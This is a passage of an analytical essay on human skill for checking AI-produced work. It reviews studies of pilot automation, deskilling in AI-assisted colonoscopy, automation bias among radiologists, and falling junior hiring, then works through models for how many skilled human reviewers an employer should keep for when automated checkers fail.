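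The pilots were still good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). They were also weaker at diagnosing failures, which is probably the closest of these skills to checking.

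Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so the study can't show how much anyone had declined. According to Inside Science, the study also suggests that how well pilots keep their cognitive skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged while the automation flies. If so, an engineer who works through each AI-written change might keep skills that a colleague who skims the changes would lose, and premise 3 would be false for the first engineer.

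Other studies are less reassuring about manual control. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments, without automation. Their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence, although they believed they were still highly skilled. So an employer can't find out whether reviewers have kept their skills just by asking them.

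Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) also found a significant effect of practice and training among 57 Airbus pilots. These findings can fit with Casner's result, because pilots may lose some precision but keep enough control to fly safely. Bainbridge had expected fine adjustments of strength and timing to suffer most.

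But flying by hand is the production skill here, and premise 3 is about checking. To test premise 3, researchers would also have to find out whether the pilots who flew worst by hand missed more of the autopilot's mistakes.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The tool was switched on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

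Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after the AI tool arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the tool arrived (795) | After it arrived (648) |
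|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Share with cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Only the fall in the first row, the study's main measure, was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

### Why detection may have fallen

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload could have made doctors miss more. But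 the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so doctors who were no longer screening may not have been busier overall.

A change in the patients seems a more serious possibility. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms hardly changed the result. However, more than a third of the colonoscopies had no recorded reason, so the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment didn't account for.

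Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had the tool, though this difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would be lower both with and without AI. The same pattern might also appear if doctors had come to rely on the tool.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises other published criticism. One objection is that the secondary measures did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if doctors had really lost skill. But the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main measure, so a larger study might well have found that fall significant too. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't fall at all, but doctors found so few that the study could have missed a large change.

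Critics also point out that the study had only 19 doctors. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could be chance. The overall result therefore depends heavily on a few doctors who started with high detection rates. Some of them may have been lucky in the first period, which could explain why their rates fell the most, but not why the average fell.

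Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period without AI, so they were still getting a lot of unaided practice. Osmani doubts that someone with more than 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were looking less carefully.

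Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
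| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. The figures for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, but a lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study looks unlikely. However, the two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian one excluded the smallest polyps.

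Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken doctors' unaided detection only while they are still using it for other patients. But the third phase of their study averaged results over many colonoscopies, during which the doctors' detection could have recovered. An organisation needs to know how well its staff will check on the day its AI fails.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues fits less well with this explanation. Across more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline, even though the doctors were using AI in other cases. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered one centre, the team included developers of the AI system, and ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

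The next generation may also do better than Bainbridge feared. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI scored better on later quality measures than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

### Following a wrong suggestion

A checker who has kept the skill may still not use it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing what a mammogram shows. They saw a suggested rating for each one, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

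| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions better than their colleagues but still got more than half of those cases wrong. These radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average.

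These figures probably overstate the problem in hospitals. Real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how well they would have rated the same 12 unaided. Some of those mammograms may just have been difficult.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without AI but only 39% with it. The readers had the skill to find many of those cancers, because they found them without AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

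Experience may protect people better when a suggestion is easy to check. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as normal 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without AI. A mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look, whereas a BI-RADS rating sums up the whole examination. If the AI misses an aneurysm, however, the reader has no mark to check.

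Whether advice comes from a machine may matter less than the term "automation bias" implies. Sánchez mentions an experiment in which wrong advice worsened physicians' diagnoses by a similar amount whether they thought the advice came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose an engineer approves an AI-written change that renames a database column, and that night the company's billing program fails because it still uses the old name. The engineer may have lost the skill to see why renaming a column is risky. Or they may have had a doubt but dropped it because an AI reviewer had passed the change. Or they may have known the risk and looked for programs that use the column, but missed the billing program because they didn't know an AI agent had added it the week before.

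Bainbridge describes the last kind of failure in process plants. Operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time for that, however skilled they are. The same kind of failure makes Casner's results harder to interpret, because a pilot who can't say where the aircraft is may have forgotten how to work it out or may just have stopped following the flight.

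An employer could tell these failures apart by planting faults in work and testing the same person under different conditions:

| The checker | Without AI, after time to study the system | With wrong AI advice, after time to study the system | Without AI, at short notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has lost the skill | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Has the skill but defers to AI | Good | Poor | Good |
| Has the skill but has lost track of the system | Good | Good | Poor |

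People may have more than one of these problems, and some results don't fit into a single row. Budzyń and colleagues think the Polish doctors may have become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. That isn't quite deference, because the doctors had no advice to follow, but it isn't a loss of skill either. Researchers could test this explanation by telling the doctors that a colleague will re-examine each patient straight afterwards. If the doctors immediately found more adenomas, they must have kept the skill.

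The obvious way to restore a lost skill is to practice it, and regulators already require pilots and reactor operators to do so. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or else giving them a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so trainers also have to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in.

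More practice may do little for a checker who defers to the AI. The very experienced radiologists read mammograms for a living, and wrong suggestions still misled them. Teaching people about AI doesn't reliably prevent this either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who received some wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

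RSNA lists other possible safeguards, such as showing how confident the AI is and making users feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammography experiment didn't test them. An employer could also require checkers to record their own answer before they see the AI's, though this would use up some of the time that AI saves. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

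Inserting faults into AI-written work would give reviewers a reason to stay alert, but Bainbridge warns against deliberately making an automatic system fail more often, because operators will stop trusting it. Some distrust may be useful in code review, where a false alarm does less harm than in an industrial plant. An employer who tries this should also track the false-alarm rate.

Reviewers who have lost track of the system need time to catch up on recent changes, or regular work that keeps them informed. An engineer who spends a day a week on programming exercises may stay skilled but will learn nothing about the billing program that an agent added last week. Spending that day writing code for the company's own software can maintain the engineer's skill and also keep them up to date.

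## Where the next senior reviewers come from

An employer that keeps its current reviewers in practice still has to replace them when they leave. Most of these reviewers learned by doing junior work, such as fixing small bugs or reading routine contracts, and AI now does a lot of that work. If premise 4 is even partly right, employers who stop giving such work to juniors will later struggle to find people who can check what AI produces.

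An employer can foresee a shortage of senior reviewers and still have little reason to train juniors. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms won't pay to teach skills that a worker can take to a rival. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano explains that firms used to train juniors anyway because juniors earned them money while learning. A law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI does the review, the firm has to pay for the training and may then lose the lawyer to a competitor that spent nothing. Each firm saves money by leaving the training to others, although all of them need trained people.

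### A hypothetical shortage

In this made-up example, a small industry has 100 senior reviewers, 5% of them leave each year, and training a new one takes eight years. Five people have to qualify each year to keep the number at 100, so about 40 are in training at any time. If employers stop hiring juniors now, those 40 will replace everyone who leaves over the next eight years. After that, the number of senior reviewers will fall by 5% a year.

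| Years after junior hiring stops | Reviewers if hiring never resumes | Reviewers if hiring resumes in year 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 95 | 95 |
| 13 | 77 | 77 |
| 16 | 66 | 66 |
| 18 | 60 | 70 |

The fall in the number of reviewers isn't visible until nine years after employers decide to cut junior hiring. Even if they then immediately go back to hiring five juniors a year, a third of the reviewers will have left before the first new one qualifies.

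### Are employers hiring fewer juniors?

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records from the company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. That gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and older workers show no comparable gap.

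If employers in the hypothetical industry cut junior hiring by 19% instead of stopping it, they would still have 92 reviewers in year 18. The decline in the payroll figures is therefore far from a collapse. The figures also include occupations such as customer service, where few juniors would have become expert reviewers. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study monthly, shows large declines in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 and growth among those over 34.

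Something other than AI may explain part of the gap. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work may have made juniors harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, then adjusted for some of these differences:

| Adjusted for | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
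|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost nothing, though the measure of exposure to them comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Education explains about half, and the −8.0 is no longer statistically significant. This is hard to interpret because the pandemic may have harmed graduates' job prospects for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

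Earlier over-hiring doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the fall, since leaving out technology firms and computer occupations changes little. Young people in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30, far more than they had gained.

The timing of the decline suggests that AI did not cause all of it, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) indicates. According to the dashboard, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and non-AI factors probably drove the earlier part. The dashboard's October 2026 update gives another reason for caution, because employment of young women fell over the previous year not only in the most exposed fifth of occupations (by 5.4%) but also in the least exposed (by 3.6%). Employment of young men fell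 by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed.

In a second study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms that adopted generative AI with other firms, using LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 had done by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters and other firms had moved in parallel since 2015. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. The main cause was again less hiring. Senior employment showed no such break.

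Adopters are larger than other firms and could have reacted differently to rising interest rates. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this with earlier surprise changes in monetary policy and found no sign that junior employment at adopting firms was more sensitive to them. They were surprised by how early the decline began, and suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior tasks soon. If those firms overestimated AI, the decline may be temporary.

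Other studies disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, and a British study that found slower hiring at firms highly exposed to AI, especially of juniors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) mentions work that finds no distinct drop in junior hiring since language models arrived, and a study in which remote work accounts for much of AI's apparent effect. Junior hiring in some exposed jobs has probably weakened, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

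### Who pays for an apprenticeship

Economists have modeled what happens to training when AI can do a junior's work. In *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), a master trains an apprentice who has no money to pay for the training and can't simply promise to pay later (Kellogg Insight, 2026). The apprentice works in exchange for the training, so the master wants to prolong it.

The main result involves the number e, about 2.718, and a simplified version shows where it comes from. Suppose a fully trained apprentice produces X a year, and both people discount the future at a rate r. The apprentice works unpaid but will leave once it pays better to use what they already know than to wait for the rest. To prevent this, the master teaches slowly enough that the apprentice's output grows at rate r, which means that an apprentice with t years left produces Xe^(−rt). A longer apprenticeship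 gives the master more years of work but has to start from a lower level. Valued at the start, T years of apprenticeship are worth this much to the master:

T × X × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r, and the apprentice then starts at X/e. If r is 10%, training lasts ten years and the apprentice starts at 37% of full output.

If AI alone produces less than about 37% (1/e) of what a graduate of the apprenticeship produces, it changes nothing, because even a new apprentice is more productive. If AI produces more than that, the master has to teach the apprentice everything AI can do before getting any useful work in return. Suppose a graduate produces $200,000 of work a year. If AI alone produces $50,000, or 25% of that, the apprenticeship doesn't change. If AI improves to $100,000, or 50%, the apprenticeship length that is best for the master falls from ten years to about seven. As AI approaches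 the graduate's level, the master has nothing left to sell and stops training people.

AI can also make graduates more productive, which raises X and makes training more attractive. Rayo calls this "a race between the two" effects, so apprenticeships don't necessarily disappear in the model. They are most at risk where AI can do most of an expert's work but adds little to what the expert can do.

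In Ide's (2025) model, from *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, novices do routine tasks for an expert and eventually become as skilled as that expert. They would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so they can offer only their labour. When machines take over some of the routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The rest go to weaker experts, learn less, and later pass on less. Output rises at first but may grow more slowly afterwards, even if the number of junior jobs never falls. An industry could therefore have plenty of juniors and still end up with worse reviewers. The opposite happens if automation lets the best experts run so many more projects that they take on more novices in total.

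The third model is about checking itself. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to verify it becomes the main limit on the economy. Expertise fades at a constant rate and grows with education multiplied by practice, so education alone produces no new experts. Practice is the time spent on routine work plus σ times the time spent on simulated work, where σ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how realistic the simulation is. If firms give all the routine work to AI and nobody pays for simulations, the stock of people able to verify shrinks, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who correct AI output create the data that trains AI to replace them.

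All three models assume that people become experts through work, so they show what would follow if premise 4 were true but can't be evidence for it. Ide's model depends less on production than the others might suggest, because juniors in it learn by working closely with a good expert. A junior who spent the day reviewing AI-written code beside a senior engineer might learn just as much as by writing it, provided the engineer had a reason to want them there.

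### Juniors with a job but little practice

Trainees can keep their positions but lose hands-on practice, as has happened in robotic surgery. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane compared robotic and traditional surgery over two years at five sites, and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. A traditional operation needs extra hands, so trainees help and gradually take over more of it. With a robot, the senior surgeon can do nearly everything from a console, and trainees mostly watch. Only a minority became competent at robotic surgery. They specialised in it early, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

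Beane studied how trainees learn to operate, not how they learn to judge operations. But the hospitals were still admitting trainees, so counting them would not have revealed that only a minority were learning to operate well. That minority's success suggests that rehearsal helps, although the trainees who rehearsed the most may simply have been the most determined.

Something similar may be happening in software. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who mostly decided whether to use AI by asking themselves if they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." This is a sensible rule for someone who has had time to learn without AI, but some teams now set deadlines that assume developers will use it. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox", in which AI makes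 learning shallower just as employers start asking juniors for better judgement. That fits Shen and Tamkin's trial, though the interviews show only what juniors thought was happening to them.

AI also makes it harder for seniors to see what juniors have learned. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, interviewed 15 mentors and administrators from Google Summer of Code, a programme that brings newcomers into open-source projects and relies on some of them returning as mentors. Mentors used to be able to tell who was capable from small starter tasks, but applicants can now have AI complete them. One mentor chose an applicant with a good proposal who didn't know how to run basic commands. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. Checking took time that mentors would once have spent on teaching, and one organisation had left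 the programme because it couldn't keep up. The researchers didn't interview any newcomers, some of whom may have been learning more than their mentors realised.

Some projects banned AI-written code, but mentors found it nearly impossible to tell who or what had written a contribution. Requiring contributors to explain their code worked better, because asking for an explanation is also a way of teaching.

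Freelancers have even less protection. According to Rajpal, whose interview study is unfinished, clients increasingly generate routine work with AI and hire freelancers to correct it for less money, as happened to translators. An employee who moves from writing to correcting may still get training from the employer, but freelancers learn mainly through paid work, so what they can learn depends on what clients hire them to do.

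### Training without the junior work

A firm can replace some of the lost practice with simulations. The exercises described earlier, in finding planted bugs and repairing broken programs, are simple, and AI could produce any number of them cheaply. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to beat ordinary on-the-job training eventually, but they give no measurement of σ for any profession. Simulated practice also makes Becker's problem worse, because the firm earns nothing when a junior reviews an invented contract instead of a real one. The firm, the trainee or a public body has to pay for the practice.

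Supervised practice on real work costs less because the firm can use the result. A senior engineer could give a junior a small change to write without AI, then compare it with the AI's version. This mainly requires the senior's time, which is also what Google Summer of Code's mentors are short of.

AI tutors might save some of that time. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. But in a second trial, with 120 people, those who had unrestricted use of a chatbot while studying scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The better result came when the learner did the work and AI gave the feedback. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether a tutor can replace years of experience.

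Faster training would also make a shortage easier to repair. In the hypothetical industry, if juniors hired from year nine onward trained for four years, the number of reviewers would fall to a low of 81 instead of 66.

The market may also correct itself. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms that respond to AI by freezing junior hiring. This creates a "lost cohort" with few chances to learn, then a shortage of seniors, then a surge in junior hiring. Firms eventually return to their old ratio of juniors to seniors if AI only makes workers more productive, but they permanently need fewer juniors if it makes juniors learn faster. The model predicts no permanent collapse, but the recovery can overshoot several times, and errors that get through during a shortage may do lasting harm.

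The most hopeful reply is that AI will be able to do the checking before the shortage arrives. In the example, the number of reviewers starts to fall in year nine, which would be 2035. AI code reviewers improved a great deal in the first half of 2026 alone, and by 2044 an industry might not need even the 60 human reviewers who are left. Rajpal also expects AI to take over the correction work freelancers now do.

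But like AI-written tests, an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI that produced the work, and Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence. An employer could test for shared errors by having experts look for mistakes that both systems missed, which requires keeping some experts.

Stopping junior training is also much harder to reverse than continuing it. Employers who keep training juniors will have spent money on reviewers they didn't need if AI checkers turn out to work well. But if the checkers work poorly, employers who stopped will wait eight years for new reviewers and have fewer seniors left to teach them.

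## How many people need to keep production skills

An employer that wants to keep some experts has to decide how many. Gan and Gan suggest a way to calculate it. Suppose a company uses AI to maintain an important piece of software, and an automated analysis service does much of the checking. One day the service goes down, or a redesign puts part of the code outside what it can analyse. The code still compiles, so new changes keep coming, and company policy says that experienced staff will review them instead. Whether those staff can do it depends on four things:

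- *Which errors they must catch.* The company has to name the kind of error, the share that people should catch and the false-alarm rate it can accept.
- *What evidence remains.* Ordinary tests or a second tool may still work when the main checker doesn't.
- *How fast their ability fades.* This includes losses when people leave.
- *How long help takes to arrive.* Someone may repair the checker, or the company may have to train people.

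The answer is the number of people who can check AI output unaided. These people all have to keep producing only if premise 3 is right and checkers lose their judgement when they stop producing.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

In Gan and Gan's model, a company decides each period how much routine work to leave to people for practice and how much to spend on training. Without either, its staff lose 15% of their skill per period. The automated checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The company bears the full harm from every error it misses, and chooses the policy with the lowest total cost.

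The table compares simulated outcomes for companies with three different checkers, all at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The simulation's parameters are made up. Each failure comes after a long period in which the checker worked.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
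| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The company with the best checker gives its staff no routine practice and only a little training. When the checker fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much better than the 12.6% that people with no training for the task would catch. They recover most of the difference within ten periods, but only because new training in this simulation starts to help after one period.

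Skill fades in the model because people and the checker partly do the same job. The model measures evidence in units of d′², which add up when the sources are independent. If untrained staff gain one unit of skill, the share of errors caught rises from 13% to 30% with no checker, from 47% to 59% with the weakest checker, and from 99.1% to 99.4% with the best. Because the checker works most of the time, a company with a very good one gains little from extra skill and pays for less of it.

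Averaged over the periods when the checkers work and the periods when they fail, the company with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the company with the weakest. The company with the best checker does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0%. But the overall averages assume that errors are equally common at all times. A redesign that disables the checker might also introduce bugs, and an attacker would wait for a failure.

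A better checker doesn't always weaken the reserve. Gan and Gan's result can fail in several situations:

- A tool may produce warnings that only an expert can interpret, so a better tool makes experts more valuable.
- People may contribute nothing while the checker works. In that case, improving it can't make them less useful on ordinary days.
- The company may tolerate very few false alarms (under about 2.3%) and have a checker that catches fewer than half of the errors without skilled people. Reviewers who may flag only near-certain errors might ignore one hint but act on two, so better evidence from the checker can make their own more useful.
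- Skill may fade slowly, or cheap training may replace the lost practice.

A company can also set a minimum level of skill, such as enough to catch half of the errors without the checker. This adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because companies using them already have that much skill. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.70 to 0.81 in the model's units. That is still well below the 1.20 that the company with the middle checker pays, so in this illustration, buying the best checker and paying for the extra skill is much better than settling for a worse checker.

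Companies that don't bear all the harm from their errors have less reason to do this voluntarily. If the company with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, its staff catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails.

### Covering the gap before training helps

Promising to train people after a failure doesn't protect the work that comes in before they finish. Gan and Gan have a simple rule for how much skill a company needs at the start. Suppose the company needs a skill level of 1 throughout the failure and keeps 90% of its skill from each period to the next. It starts training people when the checker fails, but the training doesn't add to its skill until four periods later.

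| Periods since the failure | Skill left after starting with 1 | Skill left after starting with 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The company loses a tenth of its skill three times before the new training counts, so it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required level. In general, if a share q of the skill survives each period and training takes L periods to count, the company has to start with 1/q^(L−1) times the required level.

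It can manage with less if reviewing by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if the failure ends early. Planning therefore requires knowing how long a checker's failures last as well as its average uptime. In the simulation above, a failure lasts about eight periods on average. If failures occurred independently in each period, the checker could still be down a fifth of the time, but the average failure would last only 1.25 periods and would usually end before much skill had faded.

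### A hypothetical team of reviewers

The rule can give a rough headcount. If a hypothetical company has 400 changes a week to review, and one person can review 40 unaided, it needs ten reviewers during a failure. If a tenth of them leave or lose the necessary skill each period, and replacements take four periods to train, the company should start with 14 reviewers (13.7 rounded up).

The result depends heavily on how fast the company loses reviewers and how long training takes:

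| Reviewers who remain each period | Training counts after 2 periods | After 4 periods | After 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| 90% | 12 | 14 | 21 |
| 80% | 13 | 20 | 48 |

A company needs fewer reviewers if it has trainees who are close to qualifying. If two trainees will qualify two periods after the checker fails, the company in the example can start with 12 reviewers instead of 14.

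However, the rule uses average losses, and actual losses vary. If each of the 14 reviewers independently has a 10% chance of being lost in each period, there is about a one in three chance that fewer than ten remain after three periods. To have at least a 95% chance of keeping at least ten, the company would need to start with 18.

Relying on a headcount also means assuming that the remaining reviewers are as good as before. Suppose nobody leaves, but everyone's skill fades by 10% a period, and the team initially catches 90% of errors when the checker fails. By Gan and Gan's formula, it will catch only about 81% three periods later. Fourteen people could still easily review the 400 changes, but they would miss nearly twice as many errors. To catch 90% by then, they would have to start at about 96%. An employer therefore has to track both how many reviewers it has and how well they check.

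### Ways to need fewer

A company can also lower the skill requirement, for example by accepting more false alarms during a failure. To catch 90% of errors unaided, staff need 8.31 units of skill at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 4.26 at 20%. In the hypothetical company, though, reviewers would wrongly flag about 80 sound changes a week instead of about 20. Someone would have to deal with the extra flags, so the company might need more reviewers, even though they could be less skilled.

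Delaying decisions reduces the headcount more directly. If half of the 400 changes can wait until the checker is working again, the company needs five reviewers during the failure and seven at the start. If it can suspend the service or stop making changes, it needs no reserve reviewers. A shop can probably do this by leaving its website unchanged for a month, but a hospital can't stop reading scans.

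The company could also keep a second automated check as a back-up. One as informative as the weakest checker in the simulation would cut the skill required from 8.31 units to about 6.06, and a good enough one would cut it to zero. This works only if the back-up is independent. Two services that run on the same AI model may go down together, and Gan and Gan point out that a human reviewer and a second model can both rely on the same incorrect reference document.

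These alternatives matter most when the standard is very high. To catch 99% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, staff would need 15.5 units of skill, more than six times as much as the company with the middle checker keeps. Few employers would pay for that much practice if they could delay the work instead.

### Finding the real numbers

Researchers have not yet measured how quickly people lose a particular checking skill over the long run, so an employer would have to estimate it. Gan and Gan suggest repeatedly testing reviewers on planted errors without the checker. Training records show how long newcomers take to become competent.

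The tests have to be quite large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. That is accurate enough to show that staff at the company with the middle checker (d′ of 1.65) are far below the 2.93 that a 90% standard requires. But one period without practice would lower their d′ only to about 1.53, a drop too small for the test to detect reliably. To detect it, the employer would have to wait longer between tests, use more cases or combine the results of several people.

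Testing the same people with the checker on can reveal automation bias. If they do worse than their evidence and the checker's should allow when combined, they may be deferring to the checker, although the two sets of evidence may instead overlap. The employer should also test the checker alone on cases from current work, because it can get worse without anyone reporting a failure. None of these tests measures how well people catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

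### Who has to keep producing

The headcount above is for people who can check. How many of them also have to write code, translate or draft contracts depends on which of the four premises hold:

| What is true of the work | Who has to keep producing |
|---|---|
| Most errors that matter need expert judgement, which fades without production | Everyone who approves AI output |
| Tests and ordinary users catch most errors, but the rest need judgement that fades without production | Some staff in each organisation |
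| Outcome checks catch nearly every error that matters, but writing them takes production skill | Mainly people who write specifications, tests and rubrics |
| People form their judgement by producing, but it lasts | New recruits, while they learn |
| People can learn and maintain their judgement by checking | Nobody for the sake of checking, though someone still has to make repairs |

Suppose the company has 100 engineers who use AI to write code. If approving any change takes judgement that engineers keep only by writing code, all 100 have to keep writing some by hand. If most errors are easy to catch, only the 14 to 18 reviewers from the earlier calculation may need to, as long as the other engineers know which changes to send them. Schwartz's subject expert, who corrected a French article without knowing French, mostly knew when to ask for help, but an engineer who has stopped writing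 code may be worse at recognising a difficult case.

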